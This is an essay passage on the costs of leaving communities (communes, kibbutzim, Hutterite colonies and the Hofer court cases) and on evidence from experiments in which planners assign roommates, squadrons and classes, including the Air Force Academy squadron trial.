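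In *Rights of Exit*, Green (1998) compares social groups with states. Few people think that a government may treat its citizens however it likes as long as they can emigrate. To show that members of a group need no protection except exit, Kukathas would have to show that leaving a group is far less risky than leaving a country. That may be true of a chess club, but it is much less likely to be true of a closed religious community in which a person has her home, her job and everyone she knows. In a later chapter, *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), Kukathas accepts that the role and scope of a right of exit depend on circumstances, including the group, the surrounding society and the position of the person who wants to leave.

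Exit can also harm the people who remain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving a place from trying to improve it by complaining, voting or organizing, which he called voice. In one of his examples, a state school is in decline, and the parents who care most about education are the first to move their children to private schools. Those parents would also have fought hardest to improve the state school.

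The same could happen in a shared house with a damp problem. If the two residents who have been pressing the landlord for repairs can afford to move out and do so, the other eight lose their best advocates. Hirschman also recognized that being able to leave can make complaints more effective, because the landlord has more reason to listen to a tenant who might go. Voice is therefore likely to weaken most when leaving is easy for the most demanding residents and almost impossible for everyone else.

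### Archipelago: exit as a public service

Scott Alexander proposed a way to make exit realistic in his 2014 Slate Star Codex essay, *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*. In his thought experiment, a wizard discovers a group of uninhabited islands and gives a ship to anyone who can gather enough like-minded people for a colony. Each colony writes its own rules. A central government called UniGov prevents wars between colonies, limits cross-border harms such as pollution, and makes sure people can leave.

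UniGov must help people leave as well as allow them to. It has embassies where anyone can get free transport elsewhere, and it uses military force against communities that try to stop people who want to leave. Its own capital accepts everyone, so a person who leaves always has somewhere to go. Every child takes a class from a UniGov representative about the other communities and how to reach them.

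Nozick had noticed that children raise the same problem. A community might not want its young people to learn that a place with much greater sexual freedom exists a hundred miles away. Alexander gives priority to the child, an exception to his rule that each community decides how much outside information it receives. Without that exception, a person might never learn that there was anywhere else to go.

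Alexander also considers what people owe when they leave. Suppose parents move to a community with high taxes and excellent schools, then leave as soon as their children graduate. They have benefited from the schools but left others to fund them. Alexander suggests charging them extra tax in their new home, perhaps payable to UniGov so that someone who fled oppression doesn't have to fund her oppressors. Such a tax is an exit cost, and to apply it fairly, UniGov would have to work out why each person left.

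Alexander's islands have free land and a government that is strong enough to overrule every community but does not abuse its power. Real communes had neither, and many tried to make leaving harder.

### What long-lived communes had in common

In *Commitment and Community* (1972), the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied how communes kept their members. She compared 30 American communes from between 1780 and 1860 and counted nine as successful because they lasted at least 25 years, roughly a generation. These nine generally made more use of six kinds of practice that build commitment than the other 21 did.

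| Practice | What members did | How it could discourage leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Gave up alcohol, comforts or sex | Leaving could make past sacrifices seem pointless |
| Investment | Gave the commune their property and labour | Leavers could lose what they had put in |
| Renunciation | Limited their ties to outsiders and sometimes to their own families | Leavers had fewer people to turn to |
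| Communion | Worked, ate and held rituals together | Leavers lost their friends and daily routine |
| Mortification | Confessed faults and accepted criticism from the group | Members came to judge themselves by the group's standards |
| Transcendence | Accepted a leader or doctrine that gave their lives meaning | Leaving could feel like abandoning the truth |

Some of these practices probably made people happier to stay, and others made it harder to leave. How long a commune lasted does not show which effect was stronger. The Harmony Society, a German religious commune in Pennsylvania and one of Kanter's successes, used both kinds of practice. In its early years, it kept a record of what each family had contributed, in case the family left. In 1818 it burned the record, which made individual claims much harder to prove.

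Members who left together got better terms than those who left alone. In 1832 about a third of the society left with a rival leader, and the society agreed to pay them $105,000. A group that large could threaten a long dispute over the property, while a single member had little to bargain with.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested a different explanation for why demanding communes last. According to this theory, burdensome requirements keep out people who would take the benefits of communal life without doing their share of the work. Their data covered the rules and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on their members.

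Suppose membership is worth 10 to everyone. Years of worship and abstinence are a burden of 4 to a sincere believer, who values much of it anyway, but 12 to an opportunist. The believer gains 6 by joining and the opportunist loses 2, so only the believer joins. The commune can then trust its members without watching them constantly. In this account, the requirements work by deterring opportunists from joining, whereas in Kanter's, many of them work by making it harder for members to leave.

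*The Economist*, as quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports Richard Sosis's finding that a secular commune's yearly risk of breaking up was as much as four times that of a religious one. Religious communes with more constraints lasted longer, but secular ones did not. This suggests that strict rules help a community last only when a shared belief supports them. An assigner that imposed similar rules without such a belief might annoy people without making the group more stable.

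The comparison has weaknesses, however, because no one assigned rules to communes at random. People who were already devoted may have both accepted stricter rules and stayed longer. A commune that lasted for decades also had more time to add rules and to leave records of them.

Evidence from modern communes also casts doubt on the importance of religion. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) analysed 454 American communes that were operating in the 1990s. They argue that most earlier studies compared religion and survival without accounting for other differences between communes. When they accounted for those differences, religion had no significant direct effect on survival, which depended instead on a commune's population, its age and whether it owned its land.

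Both results may be right, because the communes were from different centuries and religion could still help indirectly, for example by attracting more members. The effect of owning land is also hard to interpret. A commune that owns its land can't be evicted by a landlord, but ownership also raises the cost of leaving if members can't take a share of the land with them.

### The kibbutz: who leaves when everyone gets the same

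Israeli kibbutzim provide better evidence, because researchers can follow individual members as well as whole communities. A kibbutz is a voluntary community that traditionally owned its property in common and shared its income equally. In *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality–Incentives Trade-off*, the economist Ran Abramitzky explains why economists would expect such an arrangement to fail. The most able members can earn more elsewhere, people with poor prospects have the most reason to join, and everyone has less reason to work hard.

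An invented example shows how departures could spread. Noa, Omer and Tal produce 30, 20 and 10 a year and could earn the same amounts in the city. On the kibbutz, they share the total of 60 equally.

1. Each gets 20. Noa could earn 30 in the city, so she leaves.
2. Omer and Tal now produce 30 between them and get 15 each. Omer could earn 20, so he leaves too.
3. Tal is alone with 10.

Now suppose the kibbutz has good houses and a swimming pool, worth 11 a year to each member but nothing to anyone who leaves. Noa gets 20 + 11 = 31, which is more than the 30 she could earn in the city, so everyone stays. If members could take the value of this property with them, it would no longer keep Noa from leaving, because she would have 30 + 11 = 41 in the city and 31 on the kibbutz.

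Noa's departure also imposes an externality on the others. When she leaves the kibbutz that has no common property, Omer's and Tal's incomes each fall from 20 to 15. The rule that keeps her from leaving protects their incomes at her expense.

Abramitzky found much of this pattern in real data. *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection* (2004) describes a dataset that links people's records in the 1983 and 1995 Israeli censuses, showing who moved from a kibbutz to a city and who moved the other way. In *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, Abramitzky reports that people who left a kibbutz were more educated than those who stayed. The later wages of less educated leavers suggested that they also had skills the census had not recorded. People who joined a kibbutz had earned less beforehand than those who did not join.

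Each of these moves made sense for the person who made it, but together they left the kibbutz with less income to share. They also sorted people by ability, although the kibbutz had been founded on equality. Kibbutzim tried to limit these effects by screening applicants and discouraging members from leaving. Stanford Magazine reports that they put applicants through long trial periods, and that members who left could take neither a house nor a share of the common property.

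The magazine also explains why the founders found equality easier to accept. Most arrived young, before anyone could tell who would contribute more than they needed, so equal sharing was a kind of insurance. Their children knew more about their own prospects and had less of the founders' zeal, so the most able had more reason to leave. A group can therefore become unstable as its members learn more about their own prospects, even if its rules stay the same.

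Abramitzky (2008), in *The Limits of Equality*, used a financial crisis to examine the role of common property more directly. In the mid-1980s, Israel brought very high inflation under control, real interest rates rose sharply, and many kibbutzim could not repay their debts. Some lost much more wealth than others, which allowed him to compare them. Kibbutzim with more wealth lost fewer members and kept members' incomes more equal.

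In the example, a loss of wealth might cut the value of the common property from 11 to 6. Noa would then get only 26 on the kibbutz and would leave, and Omer and Tal would be left with 15 + 6 = 21 each. To keep her, they could agree to pay her 25 and themselves 17.5 each. Including the property, Noa would have 31, just enough to stay. Omer and Tal would have 23.5 each, so they would be better off accepting some inequality than losing her.

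By about 2010, roughly three-quarters of kibbutzim had adopted some form of pay according to contribution, usually with a guaranteed minimum. Abramitzky and Victor Lavy found that students in kibbutzim that reformed early invested more in their education than students in those that reformed later, which suggests that equal pay had weakened the incentive to study.

The kibbutzim differed in more than wealth. One with heavy debts may also have had poor managers, who could have driven people away for other reasons. *Review of: The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, which discusses Abramitzky's later book, cautions that the twelve years between the censuses are a short part of the kibbutz's history and may not represent the rest. Wealth also makes life more pleasant, so lower exit from a rich kibbutz doesn't mean that its members felt trapped. To tell whether members stayed for the comfort or because leaving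 meant losing their share of the property, researchers would need to see what happened when members could take that share with them.

Pollock's *Kibbutz Research* quotes Abramitzky on why kibbutzim are small if sharing is so valuable. Abramitzky's answer is partly that social ties discourage members from shirking and are harder to maintain in a large group. An assigner that keeps moving people to improve each match might weaken such ties.

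In a 1978 magazine article, Nozick treated the small share of Israelis who lived on kibbutzim as a guide to how many people would choose socialism. But that share, like the share of Seattle families who moved to high-opportunity areas, may not match people's preferences. It could be too low because some people who wanted to join did not pass the trial period, or too high because some members who wanted to leave could not afford to.

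### Hofer v. Hofer: free to leave with nothing

The Hutterites, a Christian church with origins in the sixteenth century, live in farming colonies and hold all property in common. In the 1960s, the Interlake Colony in Manitoba expelled members who had converted to another faith. The expelled members sued for a share of the colony's assets, but the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against them in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970).

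The Federal Court of Appeal quoted the majority's reasoning in a later tax case, *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975). Although the colony was a prosperous farm, the majority considered it "merely an arm of the church" and not a business whose profits belonged to its members. Under the rules of a similar colony in Alberta, which the court also reproduced, members give the colony everything they own when they join and anything they later acquire or inherit. They work without wages in return for food, clothing, housing, medical care and their children's education. Those who leave or are expelled have no claim to any of the colony's property, including what they brought.

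A man who leaves such a colony at 45, after working there since his teens, has no house or savings and may never have had a paid job. His wife and children can stay and receive support, but only while they obey the colony's rules. No one stops him from leaving, but he may have to choose between his new beliefs and almost everything else he has.

Under the rules of Lakeside, another Manitoba colony, members acknowledge that all Canadians have freedom of religion and promise to leave the colony if they change their religion. In his dissent in *Hofer v. Hofer*, Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon argued that religious freedom must include the freedom to abandon a religion, and that the rules of the colony in that case made this almost impossible.

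The majority's decision can be defended on the grounds that Hutterites join as adults, through baptism, and agree to the rules when they do. If every leaver could claim a full share, a colony might have to sell farmland that the remaining members needed. The kibbutz example shows how such payments could start a chain of departures. But most Hutterites grow up in a colony, so they already depend on it for their home and upbringing when they decide whether to be baptized. A colony could also pay leavers enough to start again without giving them a full share, for example by covering a year's rent and some job training.

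Canadian courts have done more for members who want to stay. *Lakeside Colony of Hutterian Brethren v. Hofer*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1992, began when Daniel Hofer Sr. refused to stop making a hog feeder on which another colony had obtained a patent. He rejected his colony's punishment, and its leaders told him that he had expelled himself by doing so. The colony then asked the courts to remove him, his three sons and three young residents who supported him.

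The Supreme Court dismissed the colony's claim because the colony had not given Hofer's group proper notice or a chance to respond. The judges did not decide whether the colony had good reason to expel the group, and they suggested that the colony might be entitled to recover property the group had accumulated. The ruling therefore protected the group's place in the colony for the time being, but gave them no money to leave with.

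Even this protection applies only when a legal right is at stake. The Catholic Register's *Supreme court ruling a boost for religious freedom* (2018) reports a unanimous decision, in the case of a man expelled by his Jehovah's Witness congregation, that courts have no place deciding a religious group's rules. Corporate Law and Governance's *Canada* (2021) quotes a later Supreme Court judgment that courts can intervene in a voluntary association only to protect a legal right, such as a property or contract right. Membership alone does not always create a contract. A person can therefore lose all her friends in a group and have no claim a court will hear.

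### Why a long life is not proof of a good one

Studies of commune survival usually measure whether communities last, not whether their members are satisfied. Imagine two communes that each have 100 members and last for 50 years. In one, five members leave every year with enough money to start again, and five newcomers replace them. In the other, nobody leaves because nobody can afford to. Both survive equally long, and the second looks more stable if we count departures.

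A commune can also end in a way that is good for its members. The Oneida Community in New York, which Kanter classed as a success, became a joint-stock company in 1881, and the Amana colonies in Iowa did much the same in 1932. Members received shares in property they previously could not claim. Measuring success by how long communal ownership lasted would count these reforms as failures.

An assigner can learn only a limited amount from the communes that lasted, because the people in them, or their parents or grandparents, had chosen that life, and some communities turned away applicants who seemed unsuitable. Shared meals and mutual criticism may have strengthened the commitment of people who had crossed an ocean to live by their faith, but strangers placed together by a housing office might find the same practices unbearable.

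Data on individuals are more informative. Abramitzky could compare the education and earnings of people who left kibbutzim with those of people who stayed. But higher earnings in the city do not show that leavers were happier there, and the census did not record whether those who stayed had wanted to leave. The best evidence would come from a community that suddenly made leaving easier. If few members left and most said they were content, the community's long life would be much stronger evidence that it suited them.

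### When one assigner controls every alternative

Someone who leaves a kibbutz can look for a flat in Tel Aviv, and a Hutterite who leaves a colony can look for work on another farm. They may lose a great deal by leaving, but they escape the community's authority. Leaving doesn't free people from the authority of a single assigner that controls every alternative. If a city's housing office allocates all the flats that poorer tenants can afford, such a tenant may leave her flat whenever she likes, but the same office decides where she goes next.

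If the office controls every bed, the usual test of stability means little. Tenants who would all rather live together cannot do so, which means they are not a blocking group. Every assignment then counts as stable, as long as nobody would prefer to have no home at all. The office could use a more demanding test by imagining that each tenant owned the right to her current bed and could trade it. If a group would then trade beds among themselves, the office's rules are preventing a change that the group wants.

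A sole assigner can also discourage departures without forbidding them or charging a fee, because it chooses where people can move. Most communities can affect only how good it is to stay and how much it costs to leave. Like a household choosing between Tiebout's towns, a tenant moves only if the gain exceeds the cost of moving. Suppose her current flat is worth 5 to her, another is worth 8 and moving costs 1. She moves, for a net gain of 2. If the assigner offers people who want to move only flats worth 5, she stays, although moving still costs 1.

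If the office trains a program to minimize departures, the program may learn, without anyone intending it, to give people poor alternatives, because people with poor alternatives rarely leave. The drop in departures would look like better matching. The program might also treat a past move as a sign that someone is a difficult tenant. With several independent landlords, that tenant could apply to one who didn't know about the move, but here the program would use her record for every flat.

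Several organizations can create the same problem together. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a hypothetical association of white residents that ostracizes one family and any white neighbour who refuses to take part. Each member is only exercising the freedom to choose whom to associate with, but the family may have nobody left to deal with. Landlords who all use the same tenant-screening software could likewise shut someone out of an entire city without agreeing to.

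Nozick's framework includes the right to found a new community as well as the right to leave an old one, and governments can restrict both. According to the website History of Rights, Canadian legislation once required new Hutterite colonies to be at least forty miles from existing ones and to get permission from a provincial board before they bought land. Hutterites who wanted to leave a colony and start another therefore needed the approval of people outside their church. A housing office imposes a similar restriction if it forbids tenants to arrange their own flatshares.

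Even Alexander's archipelago does not fully solve this problem. People can leave any community for the capital, but UniGov runs the capital and enforces the rules everywhere else. Refugees whom the law ties to one region have still less choice. What Hirschman calls voice matters more to people who cannot rely on exit, but their complaints carry less weight because everyone knows they can't leave.

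The office could restore some of that weight by letting tenants take their housing subsidy elsewhere, much as the Seattle families could use their vouchers with private landlords. It would then have to offer homes that people preferred to what they could find for themselves. But if no other landlord will accept the subsidy, tenants need to be able to see the reasons for a placement and challenge it before someone who does not work for the office.

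## Controlled experiments: what happens when planners compose groups

A housing office that controls every flat could assign people flatmates who help them. If its records show that tenants whose flatmates have jobs find work sooner, the flatmates may have helped. But the same pattern could arise because people who are likely to find work choose flatmates who have jobs, or because a new factory hired whole households. Basse, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Randomization tests for peer effects in group formation experiments*, point out that people often pick peers who resemble them in ways researchers cannot observe, so adjusting for age or education is not enough. Assigning flatmates by lot stops people from choosing similar flatmates, but a factory could still hire whole households.

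### Random roommates

In 1993 Dartmouth College began assigning first-year roommates at random among students with similar habits. New students said on a form whether they smoked, listened to music while studying, kept late hours and were neat. The housing office sorted the forms by sex and answers, shuffled each pile by hand and filled the rooms from the piles. Sacerdote (2001), in *Peer Effects with Random Assignment*, studied 1,589 of these students. Their scores on the SAT, a university entrance test, were unrelated to their roommates' scores. In earlier classes, when the college did not assign roommates at random, students with high maths scores tended to room together, and an analyst could easily have mistaken this sorting for roommates' influence on each other.

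Sacerdote found that when a roommate's first-year grade average was one point higher, a student's own average was 0.12 points higher on a 4-point scale. Shared circumstances such as a noisy corridor could also produce this pattern, but students' grades were unrelated to those of a randomly chosen student on the same floor, so the corridor is an unlikely cause. Because roommates affect each other, it is harder to tell who influenced whom, so Sacerdote also looked at what roommates had achieved before they met. Students whose roommates were in the top quarter on an index of school results and test scores averaged about 0.06 points higher than other students, while roommates from the bottom quarter did no measurable harm.

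Even this estimate combines two kinds of influence. Let *A* be a student's ability on arrival and *G* her later grade average. Leaving out constants and chance, Sacerdote's model for roommates *i* and *j* is

*Gᵢ = αAᵢ + βAⱼ + γGⱼ*,

where *β* is the effect of the roommate's ability and *γ* the effect of how well she is doing now. The same equation holds for *j*, and combining the two gives the total effect of a roommate's ability:

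*(β + γα) / (1 − γ²)*.

If *α* is 0.5, a total of 0.05 could mean that only ability matters (*β* = 0.05, *γ* = 0) or that only current grades do (*β* = 0, *γ* ≈ 0.1). Tutoring one roommate also helps the other if current grades matter, but not if only ability does. *Estimation and Inference for Peer Effects under Conditional Random Assignment* (2026) presents a way to separate the two effects and applies it to 413 study groups from a recent experiment on students' personalities. An assigner who only wants to regroup people can use the total, as long as it stays the same in the new groups.

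Roommates affected some outcomes more than others. The link between their grades had disappeared by the final year, and they did not affect each other's choice of main subject. But when both members of a pair joined a fraternity or sorority, 27% joined the same one, compared with 5% expected by chance. Kremer and Levy (2003), in *Peer Effects and Alcohol Use Among College Students*, studied a large state university that assigned roommates by lottery. Men whose roommates had drunk alcohol in the year before college had grades about a quarter of a point lower, while roommates' school grades and test scores made no difference. An assigner who balances rooms by test scores could therefore miss the trait that affects grades.

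Sacerdote also calculated what the college might gain by rearranging roommates. If two rooms each housed one top student and one middling student, putting the top students together and the middling students together would raise the four students' grade averages by a combined 0.21 points. He considered such results more suggestive than conclusive. In an earlier draft, Sacerdote (2000) reported that academically able students were less likely to keep their roommates the following year, so students may not want to stay with the roommates who improve their grades.

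### The Air Force Academy experiment

The United States Air Force Academy went further and used estimates like these to build groups. It divides each year's new cadets into squadrons of about 30. Squadron members live in adjacent rooms and eat, study and play sports together, with few chances to mix with anyone else. All new cadets take the same required courses and exams, and they can't choose their professors. *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy* (Carrell, Sacerdote and West, 2013) uses records of six classes that the academy had assigned to squadrons at random, except that it spread women, minorities, athletes and some others evenly.

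They used cadets' backgrounds to predict their grades and divided them into thirds. For the weakest third, the records implied that

*change in grade average = 0.464 × change in the share of high-verbal peers*,

where high-verbal peers are squadron members in the top quarter of their class on the verbal part of the SAT. Raising that share by ten percentage points should therefore add about 0.05 grade points. For the middle third, the estimate was slightly negative and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The plan depended on this difference. If a strong peer helped everyone equally, moving her would take as much from her old squadron as it gave to her new one.

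About 20% of cadets were on academic probation, and the academy's leaders wanted to lower that number. Carrell and colleagues wrote an algorithm to maximize the smallest share of high-verbal peers that any weak cadet had, while keeping squadrons equal in size and demographically balanced. Like GeoMatch, it combined a model that predicted outcomes with an optimizer that used the predictions, though its model was a simple regression. The algorithm filled some squadrons mainly with weak and strong cadets, and put most of the middle cadets in squadrons of their own.

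In 2007 and 2008, a lottery assigned half of the roughly 2,700 new cadets to designed squadrons and the other half to squadrons that the academy filled at random, as before.

| Cadets by predicted grades | Predicted effect of designed squadrons | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| Strongest third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The plan lowered the grades of the cadets it was meant to help by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, about as much as it was expected to raise them. Middle cadets' grades rose, the change for the strongest cadets was too small to distinguish from zero, and the average over all cadets hardly changed.

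If the designed squadrons had made no difference to weak cadets, chance would produce a gap this large about 5.5% of the time, so the evidence of harm is only moderately strong. The evidence against the prediction is stronger. Carrell and colleagues simulated the experiment 1,000 times, assuming their historical estimates were correct, and weak cadets lost ground in only 39 of the simulations. They did not publicly register the trial until 2016, so readers cannot compare the analysis with an earlier public plan, but the algorithm's design makes clear that they intended to help weak cadets.

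In the randomly filled squadrons of 2007 and 2008, weak cadets again did better when they had more high-verbal peers, so the original estimates do not seem to have been a fluke either. This also makes it unlikely that cadets themselves had changed, for example by texting friends elsewhere instead of talking to their squadron, and suggests that something was different about the designed squadrons.

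### How the cadets regrouped

Carrell and colleagues later asked cadets to name up to five people they had studied with in their first year and up to five friends, then compared the answers of weak cadets in designed squadrons with those of weak cadets in random ones. Because the designed squadrons had a different mix of people, the answers would differ somewhat even if cadets had picked companions at random from their own squadron, so the table also gives the change that random picking would have produced. All figures are in percentage points. The high-verbal cadets in the last row also appear in the other rows.

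| Share of weak cadets' companions who were | Study partners: random picks | Study partners: actual | Friends: random picks | Friends: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | +12.5 | +17.1 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| Middle | −10.5 | −21.4 | −11.4 | −10.5 |
| Strong | −2.0 | +4.2 | −2.2 | −9.5 |
| High-verbal | +10.3 | +6.4 | +11.2 | +0.4 |

Carrell and colleagues favour the explanation that weak and strong cadets split into separate groups, and the cadets' friendships and room choices fit it. The algorithm gave weak cadets many more high-verbal peers to befriend, but they made almost no extra friends among them. When cadets could choose roommates in their second semester, weak cadets in designed squadrons chose strong ones 9.5 percentage points less often, about twice the drop that the make-up of their squadrons would explain.

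Weak cadets in designed squadrons had, if anything, slightly more strong and high-verbal study partners than those in random squadrons, so a shortage of strong partners cannot by itself explain their lower grades. The larger change was that they had more weak partners and fewer middle ones. Much of that followed directly from the algorithm, which put more weak cadets together because the historical data had shown no clear harm from peers with low verbal scores.

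Only about a quarter of cadets gave usable answers. They answered a year or more after the events, and stronger cadets were more likely to reply. The fall in grades was similar among the weak cadets who replied, which is some reassurance.

Cadets could not leave their squadrons, but they could avoid each other inside them. Forming a separate group is easier for cadets than for tenants, because studying together takes only a table and living together takes a flat. As in Schelling's model, a mild preference for similar company may have been enough to divide them. Marginal Revolution's *The Man of System* connects the experiment with Adam Smith's warning to planners who treat people like chess pieces, although "every single piece has a principle of motion of its own".

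### Why the prediction failed

Sadler and Golub (2021), in *Games on Endogenous Networks*, suggest that middle cadets act as bridges. In their model, friends encourage each other to work, but friendship also takes time, which costs most to those who work hardest. Two cadets stay friends only if neither works more than twice as hard as the other. In a squadron of five who are all friends,

*effort = (own ability + total ability of the squadron) / 6*.

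Suppose weak cadets have an ability of 4, middle cadets 6 and strong cadets 9.

| Abilities in the squadron | Who becomes friends | Effort of each weak cadet |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 6, 6, 9 | Everyone | 5.5 |
| 4, 4, 6, 9, 9 | Everyone | 6 |
| 4, 4, 9, 9, 9 | Weak with weak, strong with strong | 4 |

Replacing one middle cadet with a strong one helps the weak cadets, as the historical data suggested. Replacing the other middle cadet too leaves nobody who can befriend both the weak and the strong. Before cadets have any friends, their effort equals their ability, and a strong cadet's 9 is more than twice a weak cadet's 4, so the two never become friends. But if all five cadets in the last squadron were already friends, they would stay friends, and the weak cadets' effort would rise to 6.5. In this model, planners could make the designed squadrons work by helping the first friendships form.

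*Endogenous Identity in a Social Network* (2024) offers a less hopeful explanation. Students in its model choose between a demanding standard of achievement and an easier one, and only peers who share their standard influence them. Strong peers pull weak students up for a while, but they also make the demanding standard harder to live up to. In one example, a weak student's effort is 1.62 in an ordinary group. In a group of only weak and strong students, it would rise to 1.63 if he kept the demanding standard, but he switches to the easier one and his effort falls to 0.98. The Air Force data can't show whether this happened. An experiment could compare the two explanations by having weak and strong cadets work together from the first week, which should help if the problem was missing friendships but might not if weak cadets had given up on the demanding standard.

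Unequal contact alone does not seem to be enough to explain the loss. *Estimating Spillovers from Sampled Connections* (2024) recalculates the forecast assuming that cadets spend more time with some kinds of squadron member than with others. The predicted gain shrinks to about zero but does not become a loss. Carrell and colleagues were not certain of the cause and could not rule out that middle cadets were essential. Their figures on study partners make that explanation look at least as strong as the one they emphasize.

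Evidence from another military academy suggests that peer effects depend on what people do together. Brady, Insler and Rahman (2014), in *Are You Really the Company You Keep*, analysed more than 20,000 first-year students at the US Naval Academy, which also assigns them to companies at random. Students whose company-mates were more able got lower grades in science and mathematics. But students did better when the few company-mates taking the same course were more able. Although the academies are similar, an assigner who applied the Air Force estimate for whole squadrons to Navy companies would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

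The Air Force planners had little basis for foreseeing the problem, because their large data set contained very little information about the kind of groups they were going to create. The share of high-verbal peers in the designed squadrons, at most 41%, was within the range of the historical data, which reached 50%. But it was unusual to combine that share with so few middle cadets. A few squadrons had come out that way by chance, and weak cadets in them had done no worse than others. By four of five definitions, they had done slightly better. But these squadrons were rare and less extreme than the designed ones.

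### Does it help to group people by attainment?

Booij, Leuven and Oosterbeek (2015), in *Ability Peer Effects in University*, avoided this problem by creating a wide range of groups from the start. They assigned three years of new economics students at the University of Amsterdam to 48 tutorial groups of about 40. Some groups contained only students with low school grades, some contained only students with high grades, and others contained various mixtures. Among students with similar grades, a lottery decided who joined which group. The groups' average ability ranged from 1 standard deviation below the overall average to 1.6 above it, whereas ordinary random assignment would have put nearly all groups within 0.3.

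Their results imply that dividing students into three levels, instead of mixing them, raises the achievement of low and middle students by about 0.2 standard deviations and cuts their dropout rate by 15 percentage points, from an average of about 60%. High-achieving students would be unaffected. Booij and colleagues also used their data to predict the effect of the Air Force grouping in Amsterdam. Middle students would gain and low students would lose slightly, though the loss is not statistically significant. This prediction is much closer to what happened to the cadets than the academy's own forecast was.

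Grouping by attainment also helped in Kenya. In an experiment published in 2011, the economists Esther Duflo, Pascaline Dupas and Michael Kremer worked with 121 primary schools that received money for an extra teacher and split their first-grade class in two. About half the schools split the class at random, and the rest separated the higher-scoring half from the lower-scoring half. After 18 months, pupils in the schools that grouped by attainment scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average than pupils in the other schools, and both halves had gained.

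Weaker pupils gained from separation even though, in the schools that split classes at random, pupils did better when their classmates were stronger. Duflo, Dupas and Kremer conclude that weaker pupils lost something by having weaker classmates but gained more because teachers could teach at their level. Teachers were also more likely to be in class and teaching. A planner with only the estimate from random classes would have expected separation to hurt weaker pupils. That estimate could not include these gains, because teachers in random classes still had to teach pupils of every level.

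Grouping students by attainment did harm when teaching stayed the same. Garlick (2016), in *Academic Peer Effects with Different Group Assignment Policies*, studied the University of Cape Town, which assigned first-year students to dormitories by their school results until 2005 and at random from 2006. Students from all dormitories attended the same classes. Garlick used students who lived outside the dormitories to account for other changes over time, and found that grouping lowered weaker students' grades and did little for stronger students. He also used data from the random assignments to predict the effect of grouping, and correctly predicted harm but underestimated its size.

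Teaching doesn't explain every difference between these studies. In Amsterdam, Booij and colleagues found no sign that teachers had adapted to their groups, but weak students in groups of their own level reported better interactions with other students and more involvement in their studies. The Amsterdam students met to work on the same exercises, whereas students in a Cape Town dormitory shared meals and a building. Peer effects in the dormitory were mostly among students of the same race, which suggests that living nearby has little effect on people who do not mix.

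In *Peers4U* (2026), children learned mathematics with virtual peers, who could not form their own groups. The peers were either all high-performing or mixed. Children with high-performing peers went on to create more solutions, while those in mixed groups had more one-to-one exchanges and were more eager to continue with the same peers. An assigner would have to decide whether to aim for more solutions or for groups that children want to stay in. Virtual peers also behave as their designers choose, so the results may not carry over to real classrooms.

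### Contact between rich and poor, and between castes

A planner may mix people to improve how they treat each other, as well as to raise their grades. In 2007, Delhi began requiring many private schools to reserve a fifth of their places for poor children. Gautam Rao's 2019 study compared wealthy pupils in year groups with and without poor classmates, in schools that adopted the policy at different times. Those with poor classmates were more generous and more willing to play with poor children. They were also less likely, by about 12 percentage points, to pass over a faster poor child for a slower rich one when choosing teammates for a relay race. Effects on wealthy pupils' test scores were mixed and mostly modest.

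Rao did not assign pupils to schools, so his comparison depends on year groups being alike in other ways. But some schools assigned pupils to study groups alphabetically by first name, which has little to do with who likes whom. These groups helped him show that personal contact between rich and poor pupils produced the changes. The same quota might achieve much less in a school where rich and poor pupils shared a classroom but never worked together.

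In an experiment published in 2021, Matt Lowe compared the effects of having teammates and opponents from other castes. He recruited 1,261 young men from different castes in northern India and randomly assigned 800 of them to five-man cricket teams in month-long leagues. Some teams were mixed and others had players from only one caste group. Opponents were also assigned at random. Men with more teammates from other castes made more friends across caste lines, favoured their own caste less and traded more efficiently with men from other castes. Facing more opponents from other castes generally had the opposite effect on friendship and trade. Overall, playing in the league reduced the differences in how men treated their own and other castes.

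Two leagues could therefore bring the same men together equally often and have opposite effects, depending on which men were teammates and which were opponents. An assigner that records only who shared a space with whom would treat the two leagues as the same.

### What an assigner can infer

An estimated peer effect describes the groups that produced it, so it is a reasonable guide to small changes, such as swapping a few people between groups of that kind. Krauth (2025) shows how estimates from random groups can predict outcomes in new groupings. The simplest method requires that the effect of swapping one person for another does not depend on who else is in the group. Sadler and Golub's example violates this condition, because a strong cadet helps weak ones only if a middle cadet is also in the group.

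The danger grows when an optimizer uses the estimate, because it searches for the arrangement with the highest predicted benefit, which may be one nobody has observed. In a 2011 draft, Carrell and colleagues compare their experience with that of the economist Milton Friedman, who worked as a statistician during the Second World War. Friedman used a regression to propose a new high-temperature alloy without knowing any metallurgy. The alloy was far worse than those in his data.

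A better model could predict both friendships and their effects. Griffith (2018), in *Random Assignment with Non-Random Peers*, built one using data from Indian schools where some of the girls attended an after-school programme. It first estimates how strongly each girl connects with each of the others, and then how those connections affect her. He tested it on a version of the programme he had left out of the estimation, and it predicted at least one outcome well. An assigner could use such a model to discard bad plans early, but predicting one outcome well is not enough to justify regrouping everyone.

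The assigner therefore needs to pilot the rule it intends to use. A backtest of the Air Force algorithm would have shown a gain of 0.053 grade points for weak cadets. The trial revealed a loss because it let real cadets choose their own company within the designed squadrons and compared them with cadets living in ordinary squadrons at the same time.

A pilot should also include milder versions of the rule, since a small change may help where a large one does harm. *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (2017) warns that large random groups tend to be too alike to reveal much, and recommends making their composition vary more than chance would. *Proximity, Similarity, and Friendship Formation* (2022) describes a dormitory experiment that did this by dividing students into types and drawing lots to decide which type each would live near. Planners should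 also record who spends time with whom during the pilot, rather than rely on memories a year later.

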